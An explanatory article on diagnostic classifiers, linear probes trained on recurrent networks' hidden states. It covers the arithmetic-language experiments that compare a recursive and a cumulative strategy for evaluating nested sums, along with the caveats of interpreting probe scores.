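# Diagnostic classifiers: testing what recurrent neural networks compute

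## Recurrent networks and the classifiers trained to read them

A diagnostic classifier is a small model, usually a linear one, that predicts a value from the internal activations of a larger neural network. Researchers train it after the larger network has finished training, and they choose the value based on a hypothesis about what that network computes. For example, if a network that reads English keeps a record of whether the subject of the sentence is singular or plural, some simple function of its activations should give the right answer at each word between the subject and the verb. Researchers can test whether such a function exists by trying to fit it. Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016) introduced the name in *Diagnostic Classifiers*, in their work on recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one element at a time. Other researchers use the terms "probe" or "probing classifier".

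Diagnostic classifiers are needed because of how neural networks store what they learn. In a symbolic model of grammar, a parameter has a meaning that a person can state, such as the probability that a given word takes more than one dependent to its left. Hupkes (2020) points out in *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing* that the weights of a neural network usually have no such meaning, so a network can perform a task well even though its builders cannot explain how.

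### How a recurrent network carries a vector forward

The elements of the sequence, or tokens, may be words, characters or phonemes. At step $t$, a lookup table turns the token into a vector $x_t$. The network combines $x_t$ with its previous hidden state, the vector $h_{t-1}$, to produce a new hidden state $h_t$. It uses the same weights at every step, so it can read sequences of any length. An output layer turns the hidden state into a prediction. A language model, which predicts the next word, makes a prediction after every token, but a network that gives one answer for a whole sequence may make one only at the end.

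A recurrent network can use earlier tokens only through its hidden state. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, trained networks with a hidden state of only 15 numbers to solve bracketed sums, and tested them on expressions of up to 33 tokens. When such a network reads the twentieth token, its only access to the first nineteen is through those 15 numbers. Anything about the earlier tokens that affects a later prediction must therefore be in the hidden state, in some form, at every step in between, so it makes sense to look for it there.

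The simplest version, which Jeffrey Elman described in 1990, is the simple recurrent network or simple RNN:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$ are the weights that training adjusts, and tanh squashes each number into the range from −1 to 1. This update rewrites every unit (every position in the vector) at every step, so to hold a value over twenty tokens the weights have to reproduce it twenty times. Long distances also make training harder. Training sends an error signal backwards through the steps, and in a simple RNN that signal usually fades quickly with distance. A link between two words that are far apart then has almost no effect on the weights.

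Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to get around this. It carries two vectors from step to step, the hidden state $h_t$ and a memory vector $c_t$, the cell state. It also computes three gates, which are vectors of values between 0 and 1 (σ is the logistic function, which produces that range):

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
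$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$

A candidate for the new memory content has the same form as the simple RNN's update:

$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$

The new cell state is a sum of the candidate and the old cell state, each multiplied by its own gate (⊙ stands for multiplication position by position):

$$c_t = i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}$$

The third gate then determines the hidden state:

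$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory to keep; despite the gate's name, a value of 1 keeps all of it. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate to add, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory to pass to the hidden state, from which the network makes its predictions. A unit holds its value unchanged as long as its forget gate stays at 1 and its input gate stays at 0.

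The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which Cho and colleagues proposed in 2014, does without the separate memory vector. It has two gates, a reset gate $r_t$ and an update gate $z_t$, both with the same form as the gates above:

$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b)$$
$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

The reset gate sets how much the candidate depends on the past. When it is 0, the candidate depends only on the current token. The update gate $z_t$ sets the mixture of old state and candidate, but published versions differ on which of the two it multiplies. Veldhoen and colleagues multiply the candidate by $z_t$, as here, while the later article by Hupkes and colleagues multiplies the old state by it. A value near 1 therefore replaces the old state in the first paper and keeps it in the second.

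The LSTM and the GRU both let old content pass to the next step without going through tanh again, but they update it differently. The LSTM adds the candidate to the old value, and its forget and input gates are independent. With both gates fully open, a cell that holds 3 and receives a candidate of 1 moves to 4, and it can keep growing. The GRU takes a weighted average whose two weights sum to one, so the new value always lies between the old value and the candidate. For example, an equal mix of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.5. With a tanh candidate, a GRU unit that starts at zero never leaves the range from −1 to 1, which makes it less suited to keeping an open-ended count. The LSTM's addition also helps training, because the error signal passes back through a sum undiminished until a forget gate cuts it off.

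An LSTM's cell state and hidden state are not interchangeable for someone reading the network from outside. Counts of 3 and 4 are easy to tell apart in the cell state, but the hidden state holds at most the tanh of those numbers, about 0.995 and 0.999.

*Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015) compared the three architectures at matched sizes on predicting the next character of *War and Peace*. With three layers and about 400,000 parameters each, the simple RNN reached a test loss of 1.239, the LSTM 1.141 and the GRU 1.138 (lower is better). The gated networks clearly outperformed the simple RNN, but neither consistently beat the other.

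### Looking at one cell at a time

The same study is also the best-known example of the approach that diagnostic classifiers were meant to improve on. Karpathy and colleagues took their best LSTMs, one trained on the novel and one on the source code of the Linux kernel, and coloured each character of a text by the value of a single cell at that point. Most cells make no sense to a human reader, but some do. One started high at the beginning of each line and fell slowly with every character until the next line break, so its value gave the length of the line so far. Others switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or became more active the deeper a block of code was indented. One quote-tracking cell stayed reliable over about 230 characters, although training sent error signals back through only 100 characters at a time. Karpathy and colleagues guess that such cells first develop on short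 quotations and then generalise to long ones.

They also counted how often each gate was nearly shut (below 0.1) or nearly open (above 0.9). Several forget gates were almost always open, and the cells they controlled accumulated their input with hardly any loss.

These findings are real and rather striking, since nobody had trained the network specifically to count characters. But the approach depends on a person looking at pictures. Hupkes and colleagues tried it on their own GRU, which has only 15 units and so should be about as easy to interpret as a network gets. Two units changed sharply whenever the expression switched between adding and subtracting, but one of them hardly affected the network's answer, judging by its output weight. A third unit responded to minus signs but seemed to do other things as well, and a fourth may have marked the part of the expression to which a minus applied.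 They found it hard to draw any definite conclusion from this, let alone a quantitative one, and a network with a thousand units would be far harder to interpret.

The pictures also cannot show a value that several units encode jointly. For example, if one unit takes the values 0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2 over four steps, and a second takes 0.4, −0.1, 0.5 and −0.2, neither sequence has an obvious pattern. But the first minus the second is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, a perfect counter. Inspecting single units also misleads when one unit takes part in encoding several values at once.

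### The procedure

A diagnostic classifier searches for such combinations automatically. The steps are these:

1. Train the recurrent network on its own task, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose a variable that the network might be tracking and write down, for every token of a set of sentences, the value that the variable should have at that point. This is the target sequence.
3. Run the frozen network over the sentences and save its hidden state after each token. Each hidden state, together with its target, makes one training example.
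4. Fit a simple model to these pairs. For a number, this can be a linear model, $\hat{y}_t = w \cdot h_t + b$; for a yes-or-no variable, a logistic one, $P(y_t = 1) = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b)$.
5. Test the fitted model on sentences that it has not seen.

In the example above, the classifier would learn weights of 10 and −10 for the two units and predict 1, 2, 3, 4. Unlike the coloured text, this method gives a numerical score, which does not depend on how many units hold the value. We can also check at which tokens the predictions are wrong and which units have large weights.

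The network's weights stay fixed in step 4 because the classifier would otherwise find information that the fitting itself had put into the network. The classifier receives one hidden state at a time and uses the same $w$ and $b$ at every step. It has no memory, so it cannot add up a running total. If it predicts one correctly, the total was available in the hidden state. Veldhoen and colleagues similarly chose a linear model so that the classifier would only read out what is present and leave the complex computation to the network.

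They presented the method in December 2016, at a workshop of the NIPS machine learning conference in Barcelona. The name, Hupkes recalls, came from a brainstorm among the three of them. Similar work had appeared earlier that year. In August, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, trained classifiers to recover a sentence's length, words and word order from the single vector an LSTM produces for the whole sentence. In October, Gelderloos and Chrupała (2016), in *From phonemes to images*, used logistic regression on the hidden states of a three-layer GRU that read unbroken strings of phonemes, to predict which phonemes came just before a word boundary. Their accuracy was 0.88 from the bottom layer, 0.86 from the middle one and 0.82 from the top. Always answering "no boundary" would score 0.71. Hupkes and Zuidema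 (2018), in a short version of the journal article, also mention related work by Alain and Bengio on linear classifier probes.

Veldhoen and colleagues added the idea of deriving the classifiers' targets from a whole algorithm. They used nested arithmetic expressions, for which one can write out what each of two solution methods would have in memory after every token, and fitted classifiers to predict these memory contents for both methods.

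### What a high or a low score is evidence for

Hupkes and colleagues argue that high accuracy indicates that the network computes the hypothesised value or at least keeps track of it, while low accuracy suggests that the hidden state does not represent it. Adi and colleagues likewise assume that if no classifier can learn to predict a property from a vector, the property is not encoded in the vector, "or rather, not encoded in a useful way".

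Their own results give reason for caution about the first half, because they show that a classifier can predict sentence length from a representation that has no word counter. Alongside the LSTM, they tested a much cruder sentence vector, the plain average of the sentence's word vectors. From this average, a classifier placed sentences in the right one of eight length bands 45 to 65% of the time, against about 20% for always guessing the most common band. Replacing every word with a random one lowered the accuracy only slightly, so the classifier was not relying on words typical of long sentences. The likely explanation is that word vectors have values scattered around zero, so averaging more of them gives a result closer to zero, and longer sentences get shorter vectors.

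High accuracy from a diagnostic classifier shows that the network's activations contain the information the classifier was trained to predict. Concluding that the network computes this information also requires baselines, such as the same classifier trained on an untrained network's activations or on randomly assigned labels (a control task). Concluding that the network uses the information requires changing the activations and checking whether the network's behaviour changes too.

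A diagnostic classifier can score poorly even when the network encodes the feature being tested. A linear classifier misses anything that the units encode non-linearly. For example, if the answer depended on the sign of the product of two units, a weighted sum of the two could do no better than chance on evenly spread values. This risk is tolerable for the hidden state, because the output layer in these networks also reads it linearly. Gate values, however, affect the network only after a multiplication and a non-linearity, so Hupkes and colleagues suspect that reading them requires a more complex classifier, which might then infer features that the network never uses. In an LSTM, a poor score from the hidden state may also mean that the value is in the cell state.

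Hupkes notes that the method can only confirm or reject hypotheses the researcher has already thought of, and she suggests comparing several instead of relying on the accuracy of one classifier. A low score is evidence against the particular sequence of values the researcher chose in step 2, but the network may be tracking a similar one.

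## Writing a strategy as a target value for every time step

Writing down the right value at every token is easy for a feature such as the length of the current line, but harder for a claim about method, such as "this network solves the innermost brackets first". Hupkes and colleagues used nested arithmetic, which is simple enough to write down the values at every token for a complete solution method.

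### The arithmetic language

Sara Veldhoen introduced the task, called the arithmetic language, in her 2015 master's thesis. Its vocabulary has 25 words: the integers from −10 to 10, plus, minus, and the two brackets. An expression is either a single number or two expressions joined by an operator and enclosed in brackets. Every operation therefore has its own brackets, so no expression is ambiguous. The meaning of an expression is its value, so ( 10 - ( 5 + 3 ) ) means 2.

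L5 is the set of all expressions with five numbers, and the other sets are named the same way. An expression with $k$ numbers has $k-1$ operators and $k-1$ pairs of brackets, which makes $4k-3$ tokens. An L5 expression has 17 tokens and an L9 expression has 33. The network receives the brackets as ordinary input words, and they are its only information about the structure.

Brackets matter in the arithmetic language because it includes subtraction. ( ( 8 - 5 ) - 2 ) is 1, but ( 8 - ( 5 - 2 ) ) is 5, so a network that ignores brackets will get many answers wrong. English also has nested phrases, but Hupkes argues that a network could do well on English through shortcuts that have little to do with structure, so success would be weak evidence that it processes nesting. The arithmetic language also leaves out ambiguity, irregular forms and idioms. It suits diagnostic classifiers mainly because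 people know exactly how to compute the answers, in more than one way.

### Two methods that read from left to right

A recurrent network receives one token at a time, so a candidate method has to work that way too. Hupkes and colleagues described two such methods. Both use a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first removed. Storing an item is called pushing, and removing it is called popping.

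The recursive strategy works out each bracket separately and then combines the answers. It has a current result, which starts at 0, and a mode, which starts at plus and determines whether the next number is added or subtracted. It also has a result stack and a mode stack, both empty at first. The rules for each type of token are:

- Opening bracket: push the current result onto the result stack and the current mode onto the mode stack. Then set the result to 0 and the mode to plus.
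- Number: add it to the result if the mode is plus, and subtract it if the mode is minus.
- Operator: set the mode to that operator.
- Closing bracket: pop the earlier result and the earlier mode. If that mode is plus, add the bracket's result to the earlier result; if it is minus, subtract it.

The cumulative strategy does what people do when they remove brackets on paper, where 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) becomes 5 − 2 + 3 − 7. It adds or subtracts every number at once, into a running total for the whole expression. It needs a mode and a mode stack, but no result stack:

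- Opening bracket: push the current mode onto the mode stack and leave everything else alone.
- Number: add it to the running total or subtract it, according to the mode.
- Plus: do nothing.
- Minus: switch the mode from plus to minus or from minus to plus.
- Closing bracket: pop the last mode from the stack and make it the current mode.

A plus can leave the mode unchanged because each pair of brackets contains exactly one operator. When that operator arrives, the mode is still what it was when the bracket opened, or a closing bracket has just restored it. The rule would fail without full bracketing. On 5 - 3 + 2, the mode would stay at minus after the 3, and the method would give 0 instead of 4.

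Both strategies have a variable called mode. In the recursive strategy it is the operator that applies inside the current bracket, while in the cumulative strategy it is the net effect of all the minus signs that apply to the next number.

### One expression, token by token

Here is what both methods store after each token of ( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) ), an L4 expression whose answer is −1. The oldest item in each stack is on the left.

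| Step | Token | Recursive: result | mode | result stack | mode stack | Cumulative: total | mode | mode stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 0 | + | 0 | + | 0 | + | + |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | + | 0 | + | 5 | + | + |
| 3 | − | 5 | − | 0 | + | 5 | − | + |
| 4 | ( | 0 | + | 0, 5 | +, − | 5 | − | +, − |
| 5 | ( | 0 | + | 0, 5, 0 | +, −, + | 5 | − | +, −, − |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | + | 0, 5, 0 | +, −, + | 3 | − | +, −, − |
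| 7 | − | 2 | − | 0, 5, 0 | +, −, + | 3 | + | +, −, − |
| 8 | 3 | −1 | − | 0, 5, 0 | +, −, + | 6 | + | +, −, − |
| 9 | ) | −1 | + | 0, 5 | +, − | 6 | − | +, − |
| 10 | + | −1 | + | 0, 5 | +, − | 6 | − | +, − |
| 11 | 7 | 6 | + | 0, 5 | +, − | −1 | − | +, − |
| 12 | ) | −1 | − | 0 | + | −1 | − | + |
| 13 | ) | −1 | + | empty | empty | −1 | + | empty |

The strategies diverge at step 4, where the recursive strategy stores the 5 on its stack and restarts from 0, while the cumulative strategy carries the 5 forward. After the 3 at step 8, the recursive result is −1, the value of ( 2 - 3 ) alone, and the cumulative result is 6, which is 5 − 2 + 3. At step 11 the cumulative strategy has the final answer, −1. The recursive strategy has 6, the value of the large bracket, and reaches −1 one token later, when it subtracts 6 from the stored 5.

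Each column of numbers or signs is a target sequence. For the network's thirteen hidden states, the cumulative strategy gives the targets 0, 5, 5, 5, 5, 3, 3, 6, 6, 6, −1, −1, −1, and the recursive strategy gives 0, 5, 5, 0, 0, 2, 2, −1, −1, −1, 6, −1, −1. The two sequences differ only at steps 4 to 11, and so do the two modes.

### Expressions that cannot tell the methods apart

The choice of expressions matters as much as the choice of targets. For ( ( 3 - 1 ) - 5 ), the recursive and cumulative strategies produce the same results, 0, 0, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, −3, −3, and have the same mode at every step.

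This happens on every fully left-branching expression, in which only the left-hand part of an operation contains further brackets. All the opening brackets come before the first number, so the recursive strategy pushes only zeros and pluses onto its stack. When a bracket closes, the strategy adds the bracket's result to 0, which leaves that result unchanged. Its current result is therefore always the running total.

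If we move the inner bracket to the right, the two strategies give different values. On ( 3 - ( 1 - 5 ) ) the recursive results are 0, 3, 3, 0, 1, 1, −4, 7, 7 and the running totals are 0, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 7, 7, 7, so they differ at the fourth through seventh steps. They differ at the same steps on ( 3 + ( 1 + 5 ) ), even though both modes stay at plus throughout. The values still match on a few expressions, such as ( 0 + ( 1 + 2 ) ), where the running total is already 0 when the recursive strategy starts again from 0.

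Short expressions are therefore poor evidence of which strategy a network uses. Every L1 and L2 expression is trivially left-branching, and so is one of the two L3 shapes. There are 14 ways to bracket five numbers and 1,430 ways to bracket nine, and only one in each case is fully left-branching. If a classifier trained on recursive targets does well on L2, that is not evidence that the network uses a recursive strategy.

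### Why the answers alone do not settle the question

Both strategies give the correct answer to every expression in the language, so a perfect test score is equally good evidence for either. The usual terms for this distinction come from the vision scientist David Marr, who described three levels of analysis in 1982. The computational level covers what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and procedure it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, recall his example of an adding machine. The fact that it adds belongs to the computational level, and the kind of numerals it uses, such as Arabic, Roman or binary, belongs to the algorithmic level.

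The researchers set the computational level of the arithmetic networks when they chose the task. Weights and individual units belong to the implementational level. The recursive and cumulative strategies are claims about the algorithmic level, which lies between the two. Hupkes and colleagues say that diagnostic classifiers can test such claims if each claim can be translated into a target value for every time step.

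Even when rival algorithms give different outputs, unlike these two, comparing outputs may not be enough to tell which one a model uses. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave twelve language models sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes whose unseen state emits a visible symbol at each step. They compared the language models' predictions with those of several known algorithms across 75 settings. They ruled out one algorithm because it did too well on short sequences to resemble the language models. Three classes of algorithm remained, and none matched the language models in every setting. They then examined the language models' internal activations.

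### What a usable hypothesis has to specify

The hypothesis has to give a value at every step, even where nothing seems to happen. In an L9 expression, only 9 of the 33 tokens are numbers. The other 24 are brackets and operators, and their targets depend on whether the method keeps its current value, as the running total does, or resets it to 0, as the recursive result does at an opening bracket. A description such as "it works out the inner bracket and then subtracts it from 5" doesn't give a value for most of these steps.

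In the paper by Veldhoen and colleagues, the printed pseudocode for the recursive strategy lacks the instruction to set the mode back to plus at an opening bracket. If we follow it literally on ( 5 - ( 2 + 3 ) ), the minus before the inner bracket also applies to the 2. This gives the results 0, 5, 5, 0, −2, −2, 1, 4, 4 instead of 0, 5, 5, 0, 2, 2, 5, 0, 0, so five of the nine targets are wrong, including the answer. The later versions contain the missing instruction, and the code that produced the results may never have had the error. A simple check for such errors is whether the last value of a target sequence for the result equals the known answer.

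A strategy must produce the right answer, and its targets must also differ from those of rival hypotheses on enough of the test data. The difference must be more than a change of scale or an added constant, because a linear model can multiply its output by any constant and add any other. A linear classifier therefore cannot distinguish the hypothesis that the network stores the running total from the hypothesis that it stores twice that total, or the total with its sign reversed.

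Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, worked out such differences before they ran their probes. They trained transformers, which pass a sequence through a series of layers instead of carrying one vector from step to step, to track the order of a few objects through a series of rearrangements. For each candidate algorithm, they wrote rules for the value stored at every layer and position, and used these to predict how a probe's accuracy should change with depth. If the network applies the rearrangements one by one, a probe at layer $l$ should find the correct order for a fraction $l/T$ of the positions in a sequence of length $T$. If it combines neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then pairs of pairs, the fraction should be $2^l/T$. For 16 rearrangements, a probe at layer 3 should find the correct order at 3 positions in the first case and 8 in the second.

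Another candidate algorithm first computes whether the total number of swaps is odd or even (the parity), then finds the rest of the answer by combining pairs. A probe for the order of the objects should improve exponentially with depth under both this algorithm and plain pairwise combination, so it cannot distinguish them. A probe for parity can, because it should become perfect after a fixed number of layers if the network computes parity first. Under plain pairwise combination, it should improve exponentially with depth, at least if the stored order encodes parity in a form the probe can read. A researcher who had written down only the final answer as a target could not have seen this difference.

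### Storage as well as output

The recursive and cumulative strategies also differ in what they must remember, and a hypothesis should cover this. Both must remember earlier operators. When the 2 arrives in ( 8 - ( ( 5 - 7 ) - 2 ) ), the cumulative strategy adds it, but in ( 8 + ( ( 5 - 7 ) - 2 ) ) it subtracts it, because of an operator eight positions earlier. The recursive strategy must also store unfinished results. At step 8 of the long trace, it holds the numbers 0, 5 and 0 on a stack in addition to its current result, while the cumulative strategy holds one number and a few signs. Hupkes and colleagues point out that noise in the stored values and deep nesting should therefore affect the two strategies differently.

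Two hypotheses can agree on the total and the mode at every step and still differ in what they store. Hupkes describes a variant of the cumulative strategy that uses its stack only when an opening bracket follows a minus, instead of at every opening bracket. On left-branching expressions its stack stays nearly empty, while the ordinary version has one entry for every open bracket. Classifiers trained on the total or the mode cannot separate these versions, so Hupkes chose two targets that describe the memory itself: whether the current token lies within the scope of a minus, and how many brackets still have to close before that scope ends.

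A hypothesis should also specify where the network keeps the value, since a running total is a reasonable target for the hidden state but an unlikely one for a gate.

Dai and colleagues tested storage and output together in a small transformer that they trained on a single hidden Markov model. They hypothesized that the network stores the last few symbols and applies a particular linear map to them to get its prediction. They fitted a probe that recovers the recent symbols from the activations, then combined it with the map that the theory prescribes. With a window of eight symbols, the combination nearly equalled the network's learned output weights. This is stronger evidence than decoding alone, because it also accounts for how the network gets from the stored value to its prediction.

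### When the hypothesis is too vague

The claim that the network "keeps partial results" is too vague to test. At step 8 of the long trace, −1, 6 and the 5 that the recursive strategy has stored are all partial results. A researcher could try all of them and report the one that a classifier predicts best. A poor score for one would not refute the claim, because another could still be the result the network keeps.

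A hypothesis that specifies only the final answer cannot distinguish between strategies. A linear classifier trained to predict the answer at the last token does the same job as the network's output layer, so it will succeed on any network that has learned the task.

Researchers sometimes have to leave part of an algorithm unspecified. Li and colleagues were "deliberately vague" about how their parity-first algorithm combines the remaining information after computing the parity, because networks from different training runs seemed to represent this information differently. Their probes therefore test for the parity and the order of the objects, but have no target for the combining step.

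A precise hypothesis will usually be wrong in some detail, since nothing forces a network that adjusts 15 continuous numbers at every token to match a program exactly. The running total in the long trace stays at 5 for four tokens and then drops to 3, but the classifiers' predictions on real expressions were much smoother. Hupkes and colleagues could see the mismatch because they had specified a value for each of those tokens, and they concluded that a better hypothesis would have the network take in each number more gradually.

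## Training and scoring the classifiers on arithmetic

The smooth predictions came from a single GRU, the best of twenty. Hupkes and colleagues trained twenty GRUs and twenty simple RNNs on the arithmetic language, and Hupkes added twenty LSTMs in her thesis. Every network had 15 hidden units and represented each word as a vector of two numbers, learned during training. After the last token, a linear output layer turned the final hidden state into the network's answer, a single number. Training reduced the squared difference between that number and the correct value. The networks got no feedback on intermediate results or on the order in which to solve the brackets.

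The training set had 15,000 expressions, 3,000 each from L1, L2, L4, L5 and L7, sampled at random separately for each network. The test set covered L1 to L9. The L1 and L2 tests contained no new expressions, because there are only 21 different L1 expressions and 882 different L2 expressions. The other tests included new expressions, and L3, L6, L8 and L9 were lengths that did not appear in training. L3 expressions are shorter than most of the training data, so if a network fails on them, their length can't be the reason.

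### Which networks learned the task

Three of the 20 simple RNNs had high errors even on L3. The other 17 did better, but even the best of them had a much higher error than the average gated network. Hupkes writes that they may have learned something, but that her experiments do not show what.

In the short version of the article, Hupkes and colleagues conclude more definitely that simple recurrent networks cannot learn to generalise on this task. That is a strong claim to base on twenty runs of one network size with one training procedure. At 15 hidden units, the simple RNN also has about 340 trainable parameters, compared with about 880 for the GRU and 1,150 for the LSTM. In the first paper, Veldhoen and colleagues said more cautiously that the simple RNNs did not seem to have learned a principled solution "with this training regime".

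The GRUs and LSTMs mostly did well. Their error rose slowly with the length of the expression and did not jump at the lengths missing from training, so they had learned something more general than a separate method for each length. But on L9 expressions, the best GRU made much larger errors when the expression branched fully to the right, as the shorter ( 3 - ( 1 - ( 5 - 2 ) ) ) does, than when it branched fully to the left.

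Hupkes and colleagues compared it with a recursive neural network, or TreeRNN. A TreeRNN takes the bracket structure as given instead of reading from left to right. It applies the same function at every bracket, combining the vectors for the left part, the operator and the right part into one new vector. They trained eight TreeRNNs to decide which of two expressions has the larger value, or whether the values are equal. Six got 98 to 99% right and two stayed at chance. The TreeRNN's errors grew with the depth of the brackets, but the direction of branching made no difference.

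The TreeRNN's vectors had only two dimensions, so the researchers could draw every step. The weights move a number onto one line if it is the left operand and onto a nearly perpendicular line if it is the right one, and they move plus and minus in roughly opposite directions. The sum of the three lands near one of the two axes, depending on the operator. Tanh then moves this point to where the same weights can use it as an operand again. The researchers could therefore explain the whole computation without a classifier. They already knew which partial result a TreeRNN has to compute at each bracket, because the architecture fixes it, but for the GRU they had to find that out too.

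### Scores for the two strategies

Three diagnostic classifiers were trained on the hidden states of the best GRU. The first predicted the running total of the cumulative strategy, which adds or subtracts each number immediately. The second predicted the current result of the recursive strategy, which solves each bracket separately. The third predicted the cumulative mode.

All three classifiers were linear, to leave the computing to the network. The classifier for the running total has the same form as the network's output layer, with 15 weights and a constant. It tests whether one set of weights also recovers the right total at every earlier token, where the network had no feedback.

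Over 5,000 L9 expressions, the correlation between the predicted and target values was 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that the predictions account for, about 90% for the running total and 27% for the recursive result. The squared error was also lower for the cumulative strategy, even though its targets are more spread out. If every number from −10 to 10 is equally likely, a total of nine numbers has a standard deviation of about 18, and the value of a bracket with two numbers has one of about 9. A classifier that always predicted the average would therefore have a smaller squared error on the recursive targets.

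The recursive and cumulative target sequences agree wherever an expression branches to the left, and always at the last token. A classifier would therefore predict some of the recursive results even if the network followed the cumulative strategy perfectly, so the recursive score of 0.52 is not evidence that the network partly solves brackets one by one.

The classifier for the mode was right 98 to 100% of the time on expressions up to L5 and 93% of the time on L9. An L9 expression has 33 tokens, so the classifier got about two tokens wrong per expression. The researchers did not report a classifier for the recursive strategy's mode, so the strategies can be compared only on how well classifiers predicted their intermediate results.

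Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network probably doesn't use a fully recursive strategy with a stack of numbers, and that it roughly approximates the cumulative strategy. I am more confident in the first conclusion, because a poor match with one precise set of targets is easier to interpret than a good but imperfect match with another. Both conclusions are about one network. Veldhoen and colleagues found that their gated networks performed about equally well across runs, but those networks could still have used different strategies.

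In the abstract of the journal article, Hupkes and colleagues say that the cumulative strategy explains why the network handles new and longer expressions well and why it performs slightly worse as expressions get longer. The GRU equations make the second claim plausible. Each GRU unit stays between −1 and 1, but a running total over nine numbers can range from −90 to 90. If one unit held this total, a difference of 1 in the total would change the unit by only about 0.01, so a small error in the unit would become a large error in the answer.

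### Where the cumulative strategy fits badly

The two L9 expressions that the researchers picked at random for plotting show how the predictions and targets develop. One of them is

( ( ( -9 + 0 ) + ( 6 + ( -8 - 7 ) ) ) + ( ( -3 + -1 ) - ( 6 - -2 ) ) )

The cumulative total goes through −9, −3, −11, −18, −21, −22 and −28 to the answer, −30. The recursive result returns to 0 four times, once directly from −18. The cumulative classifier's predictions followed their target much more closely than the recursive classifier's did.

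The cumulative target changes only at numbers. After the 7, it stays at −18 for the next six tokens while brackets close and open. The predictions, however, changed at every token. The researchers' explanation is that the network takes in each number gradually. A more mundane possibility is that a GRU usually changes all its units a little at each token, and any part of this change that lines up with the classifier's weights moves the prediction, even if it is unrelated to the total. Telling these apart would require testing whether a target sequence for gradual adding fits better than the one that jumps at each number.

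The other large misfit is on right-branching expressions, where the classifiers for the cumulative strategy did poorly despite doing extremely well on left-branching ones. In 2016, Veldhoen and colleagues thought this supported the cumulative strategy (which they called "incremental"), because left-branching expressions allow purely local processing and right-branching ones need a larger stack. In the journal article, Hupkes and colleagues reversed this interpretation and said the result contradicts the strategy as written. The strategy needs its stack to restore the mode after every closing bracket in a left-branching expression, but in a right-branching one all the closing brackets come after the last number, when the mode no longer matters.

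The later reading is correct about the algorithm, but the earlier one is partly right about the network. In a left-branching expression, the operator just before a number always determines its sign. In ( ( ( 3 - 1 ) - 5 ) + 4 ), the network can subtract the 1 and the 5 and add the 4 without knowing anything else about the expression. In ( 3 - ( 1 - ( 5 - 2 ) ) ), the 5 counts as positive even though it follows a minus, because its sign depends on whether the number of minus signs before it is odd or even. The network could handle this without a stack by flipping the mode at each minus, but one mistake would make all the later signs wrong.

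The network's own answers on right-branching expressions are also poor. A classifier is trained to predict the correct running total, which a network that keeps a running total but gets some signs wrong doesn't have. Low decoding accuracy on these expressions could therefore mean that the network uses a different strategy, or that it uses the cumulative strategy badly.

Veldhoen and colleagues also reported relatively high errors for the running total on L1 and for the mode on L2. The L1 errors are strange because an L1 expression is a single number, which is also its total. The classifiers may have had too few L1 hidden states to learn from. If they trained on the same mix of expressions as the networks, only one hidden state in 61 came from L1. The later publications don't mention these errors, and their mode accuracy of at least 98% up to L5 leaves little room for a high error on L2.

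### A stack that starts at a minus

The classifiers show that the mode is available in the hidden state, but not how the network computes it. Hupkes suspected that the network uses a variant of the cumulative strategy that needs the stack only when a bracket opens after a minus. On ( ( ( ( 3 - 1 ) - -5 ) - 4 ) - 2 ), the ordinary version stores four plus signs before it reaches the first number, then removes one at each closing bracket. That is a lot of stack operations for the kind of expression the network does best on.

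The variant stores nothing for the first two opening brackets of ( 3 + ( 4 - ( 5 + ( 1 + -3 ) ) ) ) and starts using the stack at the third. A network that works like this has to track the scope of a minus (the part of the expression it applies to) to determine when it can stop using the stack.

Hupkes therefore decoded two variables: whether the current token lies within such a scope, and how many brackets still have to close before the outermost one ends. She worked them out for this expression, whose value is −10:

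( ( -2 - ( 6 - ( ( 8 + ( -3 - 10 ) ) - ( -2 - 10 ) ) ) ) - ( 1 - -8 ) )

Here are the values at each of its nine numbers, with a column for how many minus signs apply to the number.

| Number | Minus signs that apply | Within the scope of a minus | Brackets left to close | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | no | 0 | + |
| 6 | 1 | yes | 1 | − |
| 8 | 2 | yes | 3 | + |
| −3 | 2 | yes | 4 | + |
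| 10 | 3 | yes | 4 | − |
| −2 | 3 | yes | 3 | − |
| 10 | 4 | yes | 3 | + |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | − |
| −8 | 2 | yes | 1 | + |

At the 8, three brackets have opened since the first minus and none has closed, so the count is 3. One more opens before the −3. After the second 10, three closing brackets bring the count down to 0, which ends the scope of the first minus. The next minus starts a new scope, and the bracket after it brings the count to 1.

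The table also shows how the scopes determine the mode, which is minus when an odd number of minus signs applies and plus otherwise. A network that tracks how many scopes it is in could compute the mode from that count.

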